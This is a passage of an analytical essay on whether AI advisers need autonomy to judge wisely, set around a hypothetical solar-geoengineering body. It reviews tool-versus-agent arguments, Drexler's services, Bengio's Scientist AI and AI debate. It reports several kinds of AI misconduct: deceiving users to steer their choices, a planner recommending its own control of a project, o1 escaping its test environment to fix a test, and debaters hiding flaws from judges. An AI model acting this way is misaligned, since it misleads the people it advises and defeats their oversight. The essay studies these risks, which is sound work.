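Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that both of the tool's steps are harder than they seem. No program can examine every possible plan, so it needs a way to choose which plans to consider. Explaining the result may be just as hard. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If designers reward a program for how well things turn out, it may do best by telling users something false that leads them to act as it recommends.

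Yudkowsky was writing about safety, but his point about search also applies to wisdom, because a tool can clearly explain the best option it found and still have missed a better one.

He also doubted that software usually waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without approval. Karnofsky (2016) later wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once assumed experts had good reasons not to worry about AI, and had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He no longer believed that they had such reasons.

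*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum post, treats Karnofsky's claim as a testable prediction. By late 2026 the record is mixed. Language models first became popular as programs that answer when asked, much as he expected, but companies then turned the same models into agents. He was right that the two steps are separable, but that also made it easy to replace "explain" with "carry out".

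### Choosing what to find out

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools even at pure thinking. A program can choose which part of a document to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run. Gwern counts these choices as actions, and cites many systems that learned faster or answered better once they could make such choices. Data that people happen to have collected mostly cover routine cases, so a program that can't request other data will know little about unusual ones.

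The advantage can be large. Suppose the rains in a region fail once the yearly quantity of particles passes an unknown level, and one run of a climate simulation shows whether a given quantity is too much. To locate the level to within a thousandth of the possible range, an analyst who has to choose every quantity in advance needs 999 evenly spaced runs. If she can choose each quantity after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and finish in ten runs, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

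She can also work in rounds. A round of *k* evenly spaced runs narrows the range to 1/(*k* + 1) of what it was.

| Rounds | Runs in each round | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Choosing questions in light of earlier answers is clearly valuable, as Gwern says, but most of the gain comes from looking at the results even once before continuing. If a delegate had to approve every round, three approvals and 27 runs would achieve as much as ten approvals and ten runs. The example is much simpler than a real inquiry, where the most valuable next step may be to ask about something else entirely.

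Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how large any difference is. A body deciding about the planet's climate might accept a slightly less capable tool because it stops once it has answered.

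Many of his examples are also compatible with bounded tools. A model that rereads one paragraph of a treaty and skims the rest directs its own inquiry to a small extent, but it changes nothing outside the request. The argument therefore leaves room for bounded tools, while showing that somebody or something has to keep choosing questions as answers come in, and that a tool will do worse if its limits prevent this and nobody else does it.

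### A stake in the outcome

Aristotle thought that practical wisdom takes years of experience. One could extend his view by saying that this experience must include living with one's own choices. Someone who has broken a promise and lost a friend may understand promises differently from someone who has only read about them. A language model has no regrets of its own, though its training text describes a great many.

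Drawing on the work of Raimond Gaita, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish. In his example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should go to great lengths to save his unconscious father. He consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows it, and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, although nobody would object if he had used an app to calculate his mortgage payments. The moral decision remains Adam's whatever advice he gets, and any remorse will be his too. Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, and a machine has had no such life.

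In reply, *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) suggests that a machine might be able to detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being capable of remorse.

Sparrow's example is more convincing about responsibility than about avoiding errors. He accepts that facts, and some theoretical ways of framing a dilemma, are equally useful whoever provides them. If a tool produces the objection that a cooling programme has no safe way to end, the delegates can check it without knowing anything about the tool's life. The adviser's character matters more when the delegates can't check the advice and have to decide whether to trust it. That is a good reason not to accept a tool's verdict on faith, but it doesn't show that the tool's objections are worthless.

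A personal stake can also make judgment worse. In some of the studies of wise reasoning, people reasoned better about their problem when they imagined it happening to someone else. And if wisdom required living with the results of this particular choice, hardly anyone could decide wisely about a programme that might last a century, because most of the delegates would die before it ended.

The philosopher Jacob Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, emphasizes the ability to question one's own motives. Whatever people want to do, they can ask whether it would be good, and the answer can change what they do. Sparks argues that a program that only maximizes a fixed measure lacks this ability. Using human preferences as the measure doesn't solve the problem, since whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or sex.

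Sparks considers a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine starts out unsure what people want and learns by watching them. He thinks this is promising but incomplete, because once the machine becomes certain of people's preferences, it has no reason to ask whether satisfying them would be right. He sees no reason to think that a machine could never make moral judgments, but he doesn't claim to know how to build one. AI Impacts reports that Linh Chi Nguyen, a judge in the competition that awarded the essay a prize, liked Sparks's discussion of morality but strongly disagreed with what he wrote about training methods. She found the link between uncertainty and moral reflection dubious.

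At least one developer, Anthropic, hopes its model Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", according to a passage from Claude's constitution quoted by the Prindle Institute.

Sparks's argument is about machines that would work across many areas of life, often with nobody else there to ask whether a plan is good. The delegates can ask this about a tool's recommendation themselves. On his account, whoever makes the final judgment needs motives to step back from, so somebody in the process must have ends. The tool doesn't need ends of its own, provided the people it advises do step back from their motives.

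### Learning by acting

AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and tried positions that had not appeared in human games. Gwern gives another example, a robot arm that moves at random. It will almost never grip anything, so a program would learn very little about gripping from even a large record of its movements. The program has to try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it.

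This is good evidence that acting can teach a system things that a fixed dataset can't. But AlphaGo could play millions of games, each with a clear winner. A first deployment of solar geoengineering is more like a single fifty-year game that nobody can replay. The decisions that most need wisdom therefore offer the least opportunity to learn by acting.

A system that needs approval to act can still learn from action. If the delegates permit a small trial and give the measurements to a tool, it can learn as much from them as if it had sent up the aircraft itself. Requiring approval does slow learning and rule out some experiments. If the delegates permit only very cautious trials, neither they nor the tool will discover how a larger one behaves. This loss of knowledge is real, but it may be acceptable for experiments on the planet's atmosphere.

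Engineers can also let a model learn by acting in games and simulations, then stop its training and use it only to answer questions. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt that the result would be a docile tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If they are right, a model may still tend to pursue goals after its training stops, so answering only on request would not be enough to make it a bounded tool.

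### Drexler's services and agencies

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, developed the most detailed alternative to a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observes that AI systems perform tasks, or "services", and that research and development consists of tasks too. Companies can automate those tasks one by one, including the task of developing new services. Together, the services could then become as general as anyone needed, which is why he calls the idea "comprehensive AI services". If the geoengineering body needed a tool to estimate monsoon rain, a development service could build and test one. Some of the products would be agents, but overall progress wouldn't depend on them.

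Drexler also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation. An adviser that aims at the best result overall has a reason to steer its client toward the option it favours. If it instead aims to describe what would happen if the client chose each option, it has nothing to gain from influencing the choice. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons, and that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

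In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler applied the approach to large projects. Several models propose plans, and independent models criticize and compare them. People use these assessments to choose a plan. Agents then carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines, and other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. In *Role Architectures*, he calls choice in this model "a human function."

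The design divides roles without limiting ability. An extremely capable model could fill each role, and a critic could read the whole file, which avoids much of the trouble with isolated workers who see only one page. But the systems that carry out the plan are narrow agents, so an open agency contains more than bounded tools. Drexler also accepts that a single agent may be best for tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving.

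Readers of the essay objected that such an agency would be too slow to compete with a single agent, and that its parts might all push for larger budgets. One defender answered that AI models of people's preferences could evaluate the plans, so people wouldn't have to approve every step. That would make the agency faster, but it would also take decisions away from the people whose choices were supposed to guide it.

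*Tools want to become agents* describes a different problem. Someone asks a planning tool for the most effective way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the most effective plan may be to let the tool run the project. In an open agency, separate critics could point out the risk and people could reject the plan, but this safeguard would be reliable only if the critics didn't share the planner's mistakes.

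In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of his articles, Drexler writes that AI has continued to develop in this direction. He says that systems with many components now dominate and that much of what people call "agentic" work consists of organized tasks. Separate roles have indeed become common, and the best forecasting system uses them. But this doesn't show that people are keeping the choices for themselves. When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, it coordinated its own 60 subagents.

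### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more restricted system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it "Scientist AI", and it would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Let *D* be the data, *T* a theory, and *Y* an event that might follow if people did *X*. The system would estimate

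P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) P(*T* | *D*)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose that one theory of the monsoon has a probability of 70% and gives a 10% chance that the rains will fail after deployment, and that a rival theory has a probability of 30% and gives a 60% chance. The system's answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%. An adviser who relied only on the likelier theory would say 10%.

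Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system to guard against harmful actions by agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

| Role | Open agency | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing plans | Several competing models | People or other systems |
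| Criticizing plans | Independent models | Estimates how likely a plan is to cause harm |
| Choosing a plan | People, with AI advice | People |
| Carrying it out | Agents with limited tasks and budgets | People or other systems |
| Learning from results | Monitors report, and people revise the plan | New data change the probabilities of the theories |

Scientist AI would be the better adviser for a body that fears manipulation, because it would have no goal that the delegates' choice could serve. It could also direct inquiry to a limited extent by identifying the experiment that would best distinguish two theories, but somebody has to decide which events *Y* to ask about and what counts as harm. An open agency could help more with these decisions because its proposers and critics can raise new questions, which also gives it more influence over what people consider.

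### People as the source of autonomy

Self-directed inquiry is the only one of the three kinds of autonomy that the arguments show to be necessary for judging a new and difficult case well. Having a stake in the outcome may be necessary for taking responsibility for a decision, but it isn't necessary for giving good advice. Acting without approval is necessary only when there is no time to ask. Delegates can direct the inquiry instead of the AI by choosing the questions, reading the answers and choosing the next ones, while tools do the rest. Whether this works in practice depends on how quickly people have to decide, how much they have to review, and whether they still think for themselves once they have a good tool.

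A driverless taxi can't consult anyone in the split second before a crash, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out. Gwern quantifies how waiting for people limits speed. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the time can therefore at most double its speed this way, which may leave it at a crippling disadvantage.

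The geoengineering body, by contrast, has time to deliberate. If its delegates spend six months of a year-long inquiry in debate, tools can at best cut the inquiry to six months, but that delay matters little when the flights would continue for a century. Drexler similarly argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. His argument would be weaker if rival states let AI agents negotiate for them and offers began to expire within minutes.

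If the tools suggest 2,000 lines of inquiry a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take the delegates 33 hours. The delegates would have to approve kinds of inquiry instead, as Karnofsky suggested. For example, they might allow any search of published treaties but insist on approving every message to a government. The tools would then choose many of the smaller questions themselves. With firm limits on time and scope, the tools might still count as bounded, but the delegates would set only the general direction of the inquiry.

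*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five roles for a user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Delegates who begin as operators, choosing each question, could easily come to defer to the tools and become approvers who sign whatever the tools produce. Gwern describes a similar change in chess. People in human-computer teams at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 the mistakes that people added increasingly decided games.

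Delegates who are worse than the tool at every prediction still have to decide which risks are worth taking and for whose sake, whereas a chess team doesn't have to decide whether winning is worthwhile. But the delegates may decide badly if they no longer understand the work behind the predictions. Michael Schrage, quoted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, argues that every delegation to an agent strengthens some human abilities and lets others fade, though this is his opinion and not a measured result.

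The body could measure how much its delegates defer to the tools by slipping 20 seriously flawed recommendations into the tools' reports over a year and counting how many the delegates reject. If they rejected only two, they would be supplying very little autonomy, even if the rules required human control.

Wei Dai wrote that it might be extremely important to make AI better at strategy relative to its technical abilities, so that it could help people think and avoid making disastrous mistakes itself. But Dai also saw danger in doing so. Another reader replied that developers could reduce this danger by deliberately building tools that improve the strategic competence of human groups.

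The difference between a tool and an autonomous agent is partly in how the model is deployed. A model that can find a deal acceptable to ten rival states could probably also find a way for one of them to cheat the other nine, and a company could connect it to an email account and let it try. But some useful tools for groups need much less strategic ability. One could list the assumptions behind the body's decision and alert the delegates when any of them stopped being true. If a single state bought up the airfields ten years into the programme, the delegates would know they had to reopen the question, and they could decide for themselves what to ask next.

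## Whether wisdom requires more than human understanding

Delegates can decide for themselves what to ask next only if they can understand what matters to the decision. Some of what matters may be too difficult for them, as calculus is for someone with only an afternoon to learn it. In that case, a tree of people or tools that each do a little ordinary thinking might never discover what a single greater mind would. If a greater mind told the delegates its conclusion, they might be unable to check it.

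### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky described a task that he thought a tree of short-lived workers could not do. Every worker is a copy of one clever person who knows arithmetic and little other mathematics. Each copy works for a day, long enough to learn some algebra, and then stops for good. Yudkowsky asked how any number of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. He chose this method because it has no obvious everyday comparison. People who have never studied calculus can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but nothing similar would let them design it.

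The copies could succeed in an uninteresting way if each carried out one small step of a computer program that made the discovery. Yudkowsky compared their role to that of a dog trained to operate a computer. None of the copies would know the program's plan, so their good sense could not influence it. This is a serious objection to using such a system for wise judgment, because the point of consulting sensible people about solar geoengineering is for their good sense to affect the verdict.

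Christiano accepted that sensible parts do not guarantee a sensible whole. He also agreed that a tree does no better than one person who can think for as long as they like, but he expected such a person to reach good enough answers eventually. In the comments under the post, he asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could really fail to match one scientist working for a year. A sceptical commenter conceded that they could match her, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, because a newcomer might need a day or two just to absorb what others had found. The ten million would have over 40,000 times as many working hours as the one.

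Christiano thought that most of what looks indivisible can be divided. He argued that a search through many proposals can replace a stroke of creative insight, as long as somebody can evaluate the proposals safely. Knowledge that people can formalize, such as calculus, is easy to spread among many workers, and intuition mostly reaches the same conclusions faster. He conceded one exception, which he credited to Wei Dai, for know-how that people can use only when they see a lot of material at once. He said the tree of workers would have to relearn it from data. That may work for translation, but the body deciding on a first deployment of solar geoengineering has no data on earlier deployments.

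His hope rests on the idea that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. Alex Zhu illustrates this in a guide to Christiano's work, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018). Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes the work take 100 times as long. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion years.

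At 2,000 working hours a year, two billion years of work is 16 trillion fifteen-minute tasks. A tree in which everyone delegates to 100 others has more than enough people for this by its seventh level. But the calculation assumes that the slower thinker would eventually succeed, which Yudkowsky doubts. It also assumes one person who remembers all that work, whereas everyone in the tree starts afresh. Zhu proposes a shared memory that the workers read and write, like ants maintaining a colony. But ants do not understand what their colony is doing, so Yudkowsky's objection applies again.

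In 2018 Christiano expected that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations of people splitting such tasks. Two years later he wrote that progress had been much slower than he had hoped. AI has since contributed to mathematical discoveries at least as deep as Yudkowsky's example, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. But Claude had learned a lot of advanced mathematics in training, so its success does not show that shallow thoughts add up to deep ones.

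### Ramanujan's missing steps

Zhu later asked a more specific version of the question in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* HCH is Christiano's tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Epistemically dominating someone means, roughly, being at least as well informed as they are. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who wrote down nearly 3,900 results, many of them completely new, often without explaining how he found them.

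A friend once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and it came to him.

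Anyone can write out the steps afterwards:

1. The two totals are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.
2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into (2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1.
3. An equation of the form *u*² − 2*v*² = 1 is a Pell equation, and the continued fraction for √2 gives its solutions: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on.
4. Taking *u* = 577 and *v* = 408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204.

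A student could check each step without having heard of the street puzzle. A comment under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that an experienced mathematician could see the Pell equation within about a minute, and that the link from there to continued fractions is standard. The comment also cites the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he moved to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan had even recorded that 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways years before he made his famous remark about it.

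So Ramanujan is weaker evidence for indivisible insight than the legend suggests. He did work in steps, although he rarely wrote them down, and long practice let him take many of them very quickly. Later mathematicians have also proved nearly all of his claims without sharing his way of thinking, so a tree of limited AI tools that could never have found his results might still have confirmed them.

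Dai objected that, to match an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan, the tree might have to work out how the AI's intuitions arise, which could take far more effort than the AI's own reasoning. Christiano replied that a tree can rely on an intuition because it has worked before, but he recognized a limit to this. Suppose that an adviser has been right a thousand times. It may always be right, or it may be right only where people can check. The record is equally likely under both explanations, so it does not change the odds between them. If the delegates began by thinking the first explanation three times as likely as the second, they should still think so after the thousandth success. The second explanation is quite plausible for a model whose training rewarded it mainly on answers that somebody could check.

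### Checking a conclusion by debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a limited judge to test a conclusion she could not have reached herself. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each looks for flaws in the other's argument. They narrow the dispute to a point small enough for the judge to decide. For example, one system might argue from a huge simulation that cooling the planet will not weaken the monsoon. The other might reply that an input file gives particle size in the wrong unit, which the judge can check just by opening the file.

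If an argument has a million steps and the critic can always tell which half contains the mistake, 20 rounds of halving narrow the search to a single step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the proposal's main theoretical result. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question (as its square or cube, for example), debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

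Experiments with people and language models as judges give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes several in which judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with human advisers, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have a reason to point out.

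### Flaws that nobody can locate

The theoretical result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported that when human debaters argued about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string would move, the dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, so it must contain a flaw, but neither can say where.

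Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater can deny that these factors exist by picking a number *X* and claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a real judge, who could learn that factoring is unusually hard. They found the physics arguments much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

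Checking random steps does not help much. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who examines 100 steps finds it 1% of the time. Distrusting every long argument would not work either, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

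Part of the reason is that experts think in concepts that other people lack. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than she could prove to a layperson step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI's short argument may become impossibly long when broken into steps that a human can judge. If the length of the human version grew as the cube of the original's, for example, 1,000 steps would become a billion.

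### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the dishonest debater's advantage by changing the critic's task. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is to be true instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question for the human judge. Alice earns a reward only if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named.

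Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she hides a flaw in the same way one level further down, his error shrinks to about one point. Obfuscation used to protect Alice because neither debater could find the flaw. It no longer helps her, because she can't show that Bob is wrong without knowing where the flaw is.

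The proof assumes that the judge answers the final small questions correctly and that an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim she might need to defend. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If *ε* is the largest chance of error in any one subclaim, the chance that the conclusion changes can be at most *ρε* for some modest number *ρ*. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. Each level must also have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computing grows roughly eightfold with each one Alice adds.

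If Alice has only unstable arguments, the method rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an acceptable drawback, since people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments.

A simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the drawback easier to see. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the published papers on a question support her claim. If most papers actually do not, she has misreported at least a quarter of those she counted as supporting it. If Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false report. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, a single false report could reverse the majority, and his chance may be only 1 in 50. The new rules therefore let Bob win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive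 to false reports.

In general his chance is at least 1/*ρ* at each level, or 1/*ρᵈ* over *d* levels. The table applies this to an argument with three levels of the same kind.

| Type of argument at each level | *ρ* | Least chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers agree | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| All of ten steps have to be right | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 |
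| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |

Unlike the earlier method, this one protects the judge on every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it has access only to the human judge's answers to its questions and not to how she reaches them.

Nobody seems to have published a test of prover-estimator debate with real models. But Li and colleagues mention a related success in mathematics, where developers trained models using one system to criticize a proof and another to criticize the criticism.

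The geoengineering body could use such methods for a question like whether rainfall would decrease, where there are many relevant studies and a few bad ones would barely change the answer. The whole case for permission is probably much more sensitive to errors. If it depends on thirty conditions about law, airfields, costs and rival states, and the failure of any one would overturn it, then *ρ* is 30 at that level alone. The body would have to check nearly every condition or reject some safe programmes.

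### Dai's argument about philosophy

Debate also assumes that people judge the final small questions correctly. That is reasonable for a question about the unit in an input file, but much less so for a claim the delegates might have to judge, such as "people cannot be wronged by a decision that caused them to exist".

A century of altered climate policy would change where people live and whom they meet, so most of the people alive in 2150 if the body permits deployment would never have been born if it refused. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this puzzle famous as the "non-identity problem", asked how such a choice could be bad for people who would otherwise not exist. The question affects how the delegates should think about their duties to later generations, though no measurement will settle it.

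Making progress on questions that neither observation nor proof can settle takes philosophical competence, and Dai thinks that people have too little of it to pass on to machines. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Very large decisions depend partly on philosophical questions.
2. Nobody understands how people make progress on such questions.
3. Without that understanding, nobody can specify the work as a set of tasks.
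4. Nobody can reliably grade the results either, because plausible arguments easily mislead people.
5. AI improves fastest at work that somebody can specify or grade.
6. So AI may become powerful long before it becomes good at philosophy, and people may not notice.

Dai discussed this possibility with Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought in 2026. They talked about whether people have to solve "metaphilosophy", the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed "illegible problems", which are extremely important but almost unknown. The non-identity problem was once an illegible problem, and a careful committee in 1950 would probably not have thought of it.

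The third premise matters less than it may seem. Nobody could specify how to write a good paragraph, yet language models learned to do it by imitating people, and they can learn to imitate philosophers too. But imitation only brings a model to about the level of the people it copies, and Dai thinks that level is too low. To go further, somebody has to tell better philosophy from worse, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about grading.

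### Replies to Dai

One reply is that the problem Dai describes is not specific to philosophy. Whenever developers train a model on human approval, it may learn to please the judge instead of being right, whether it is writing a business plan or an essay on justice. A solution to the general problem would cover philosophy too. This is partly correct, but the best proposed solutions break a hard question into small ones that people can answer reliably. A business plan contains many such questions, and people eventually see how it turned out, but in philosophy the small questions may be as disputed as the large one.

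Another reply is that philosophy consists largely of clarifying and criticizing language, which suits language models very well. When delegates ask what the world "owes" farmers whose rains fail, they may mean compensation for harm, insurance the farmers would have bought, or help because the farmers are poor. A tool that separates these meanings could save the delegates a long argument in which they use the same word for different things, and they can check its work by asking whether it has captured what they meant. This reply removes much of philosophy from Dai's list of ungradable work. But the delegates must still choose among the meanings, and clarifying language will not settle how much a person born in 2150 should count.

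Perhaps the delegates disagree about later generations because they have not decided what they care about, and no hidden truth would settle the matter. A tool could then help them decide without knowing any answer that they lack. They could still make large errors, since people can decide in a hurry, in ignorance, or under the influence of a persuasive adviser, and regret it for decades. Undecided people are also easier to steer than people with settled views. Advice would then have to be judged by whether it helps people reach a view they would continue to endorse, rather than by whether it finds the right answer, and this standard is also hard to apply.

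Christiano's plan was more modest from the start. According to Zhu's guide, it aims to build assistants that help people make philosophical progress, much as a team of 1,000 capable people might make substantial progress on metaphilosophy in ten years. It does not aim to produce centuries' worth of such progress. If Dai is right that people are poor judges of philosophy, these assistants might also help them make convincing mistakes much faster.

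### Breadth, depth and philosophical competence

The claim that wisdom requires more than human understanding can refer to different needs. A decision may require breadth (knowledge of more fields than one person can master), depth (concepts that no human could grasp in a lifetime), or philosophical competence, which a person can have with ordinary breadth and depth.

There is a strong case that wise judgment requires broad knowledge. The lease on the airfields changed what the temperature forecast meant, so somebody had to know about both. But each fact was easy to understand, and so was the connection once somebody pointed it out. A model that reads the whole file can supply that breadth, and people can still follow its reasons.

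The arguments for depth apply more to discovery than to wisdom. Yudkowsky's example is an invention in mathematics, and Ramanujan's results are theorems. A body deciding on solar geoengineering may need such inventions to improve its climate models. But a delegate could understand every concept needed to avoid the large errors it most obviously risks, such as forgetting the farmers or having no way to end the flights. These examples are a biased sample, because no human could have listed any errors that only a greater mind could see. The problem of obfuscated arguments also suggests that such a mind might be unable to show people why it was right.

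Dai's argument supports a need for philosophical competence and gives good reasons to expect training to supply it more slowly than mathematical skill. It does not show that only a superhuman mind could have enough of it. Parfit was human, and he found a puzzle that most people can recognize as real within a few minutes of hearing it, even though they disagree about the solution. Recognizing a good question therefore seems easier than grading an answer. A limited tool that proposed philosophical questions and left the answers to people would avoid much of the difficulty.

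### Whether more capable systems will be wiser

A more capable general system would probably be wiser in some respects without any special effort. It would consider more of the file at once, have more information about past decisions and detect more contradictions. Some of its mathematical skills, such as testing a claim on an extreme case, might carry over to philosophy. Dai's argument does not rule out this kind of transfer.

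But a system can become wiser and still become more dangerous. Suppose a new model makes half as many serious misjudgments as the old one, but its abilities lead people to rely on it for decisions with ten times as much at stake. The expected harm from its misjudgments is then five times as large. Safety depends on whether the system's wisdom keeps pace with the power people give it, and training that rewards checkable success does little to ensure this.

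Researchers could test part of the question with a model trained only on writing from before 1970. They would describe a policy that affects who will be born, ask the model what is puzzling about it, and see whether it finds the non-identity problem without a hint. If larger models trained this way found more of the puzzles that philosophers have discovered since, that would be evidence that philosophical competence grows with general ability. The test would cover only puzzles that people have already recognized, and it would provide little evidence about whether the models' answers were good.
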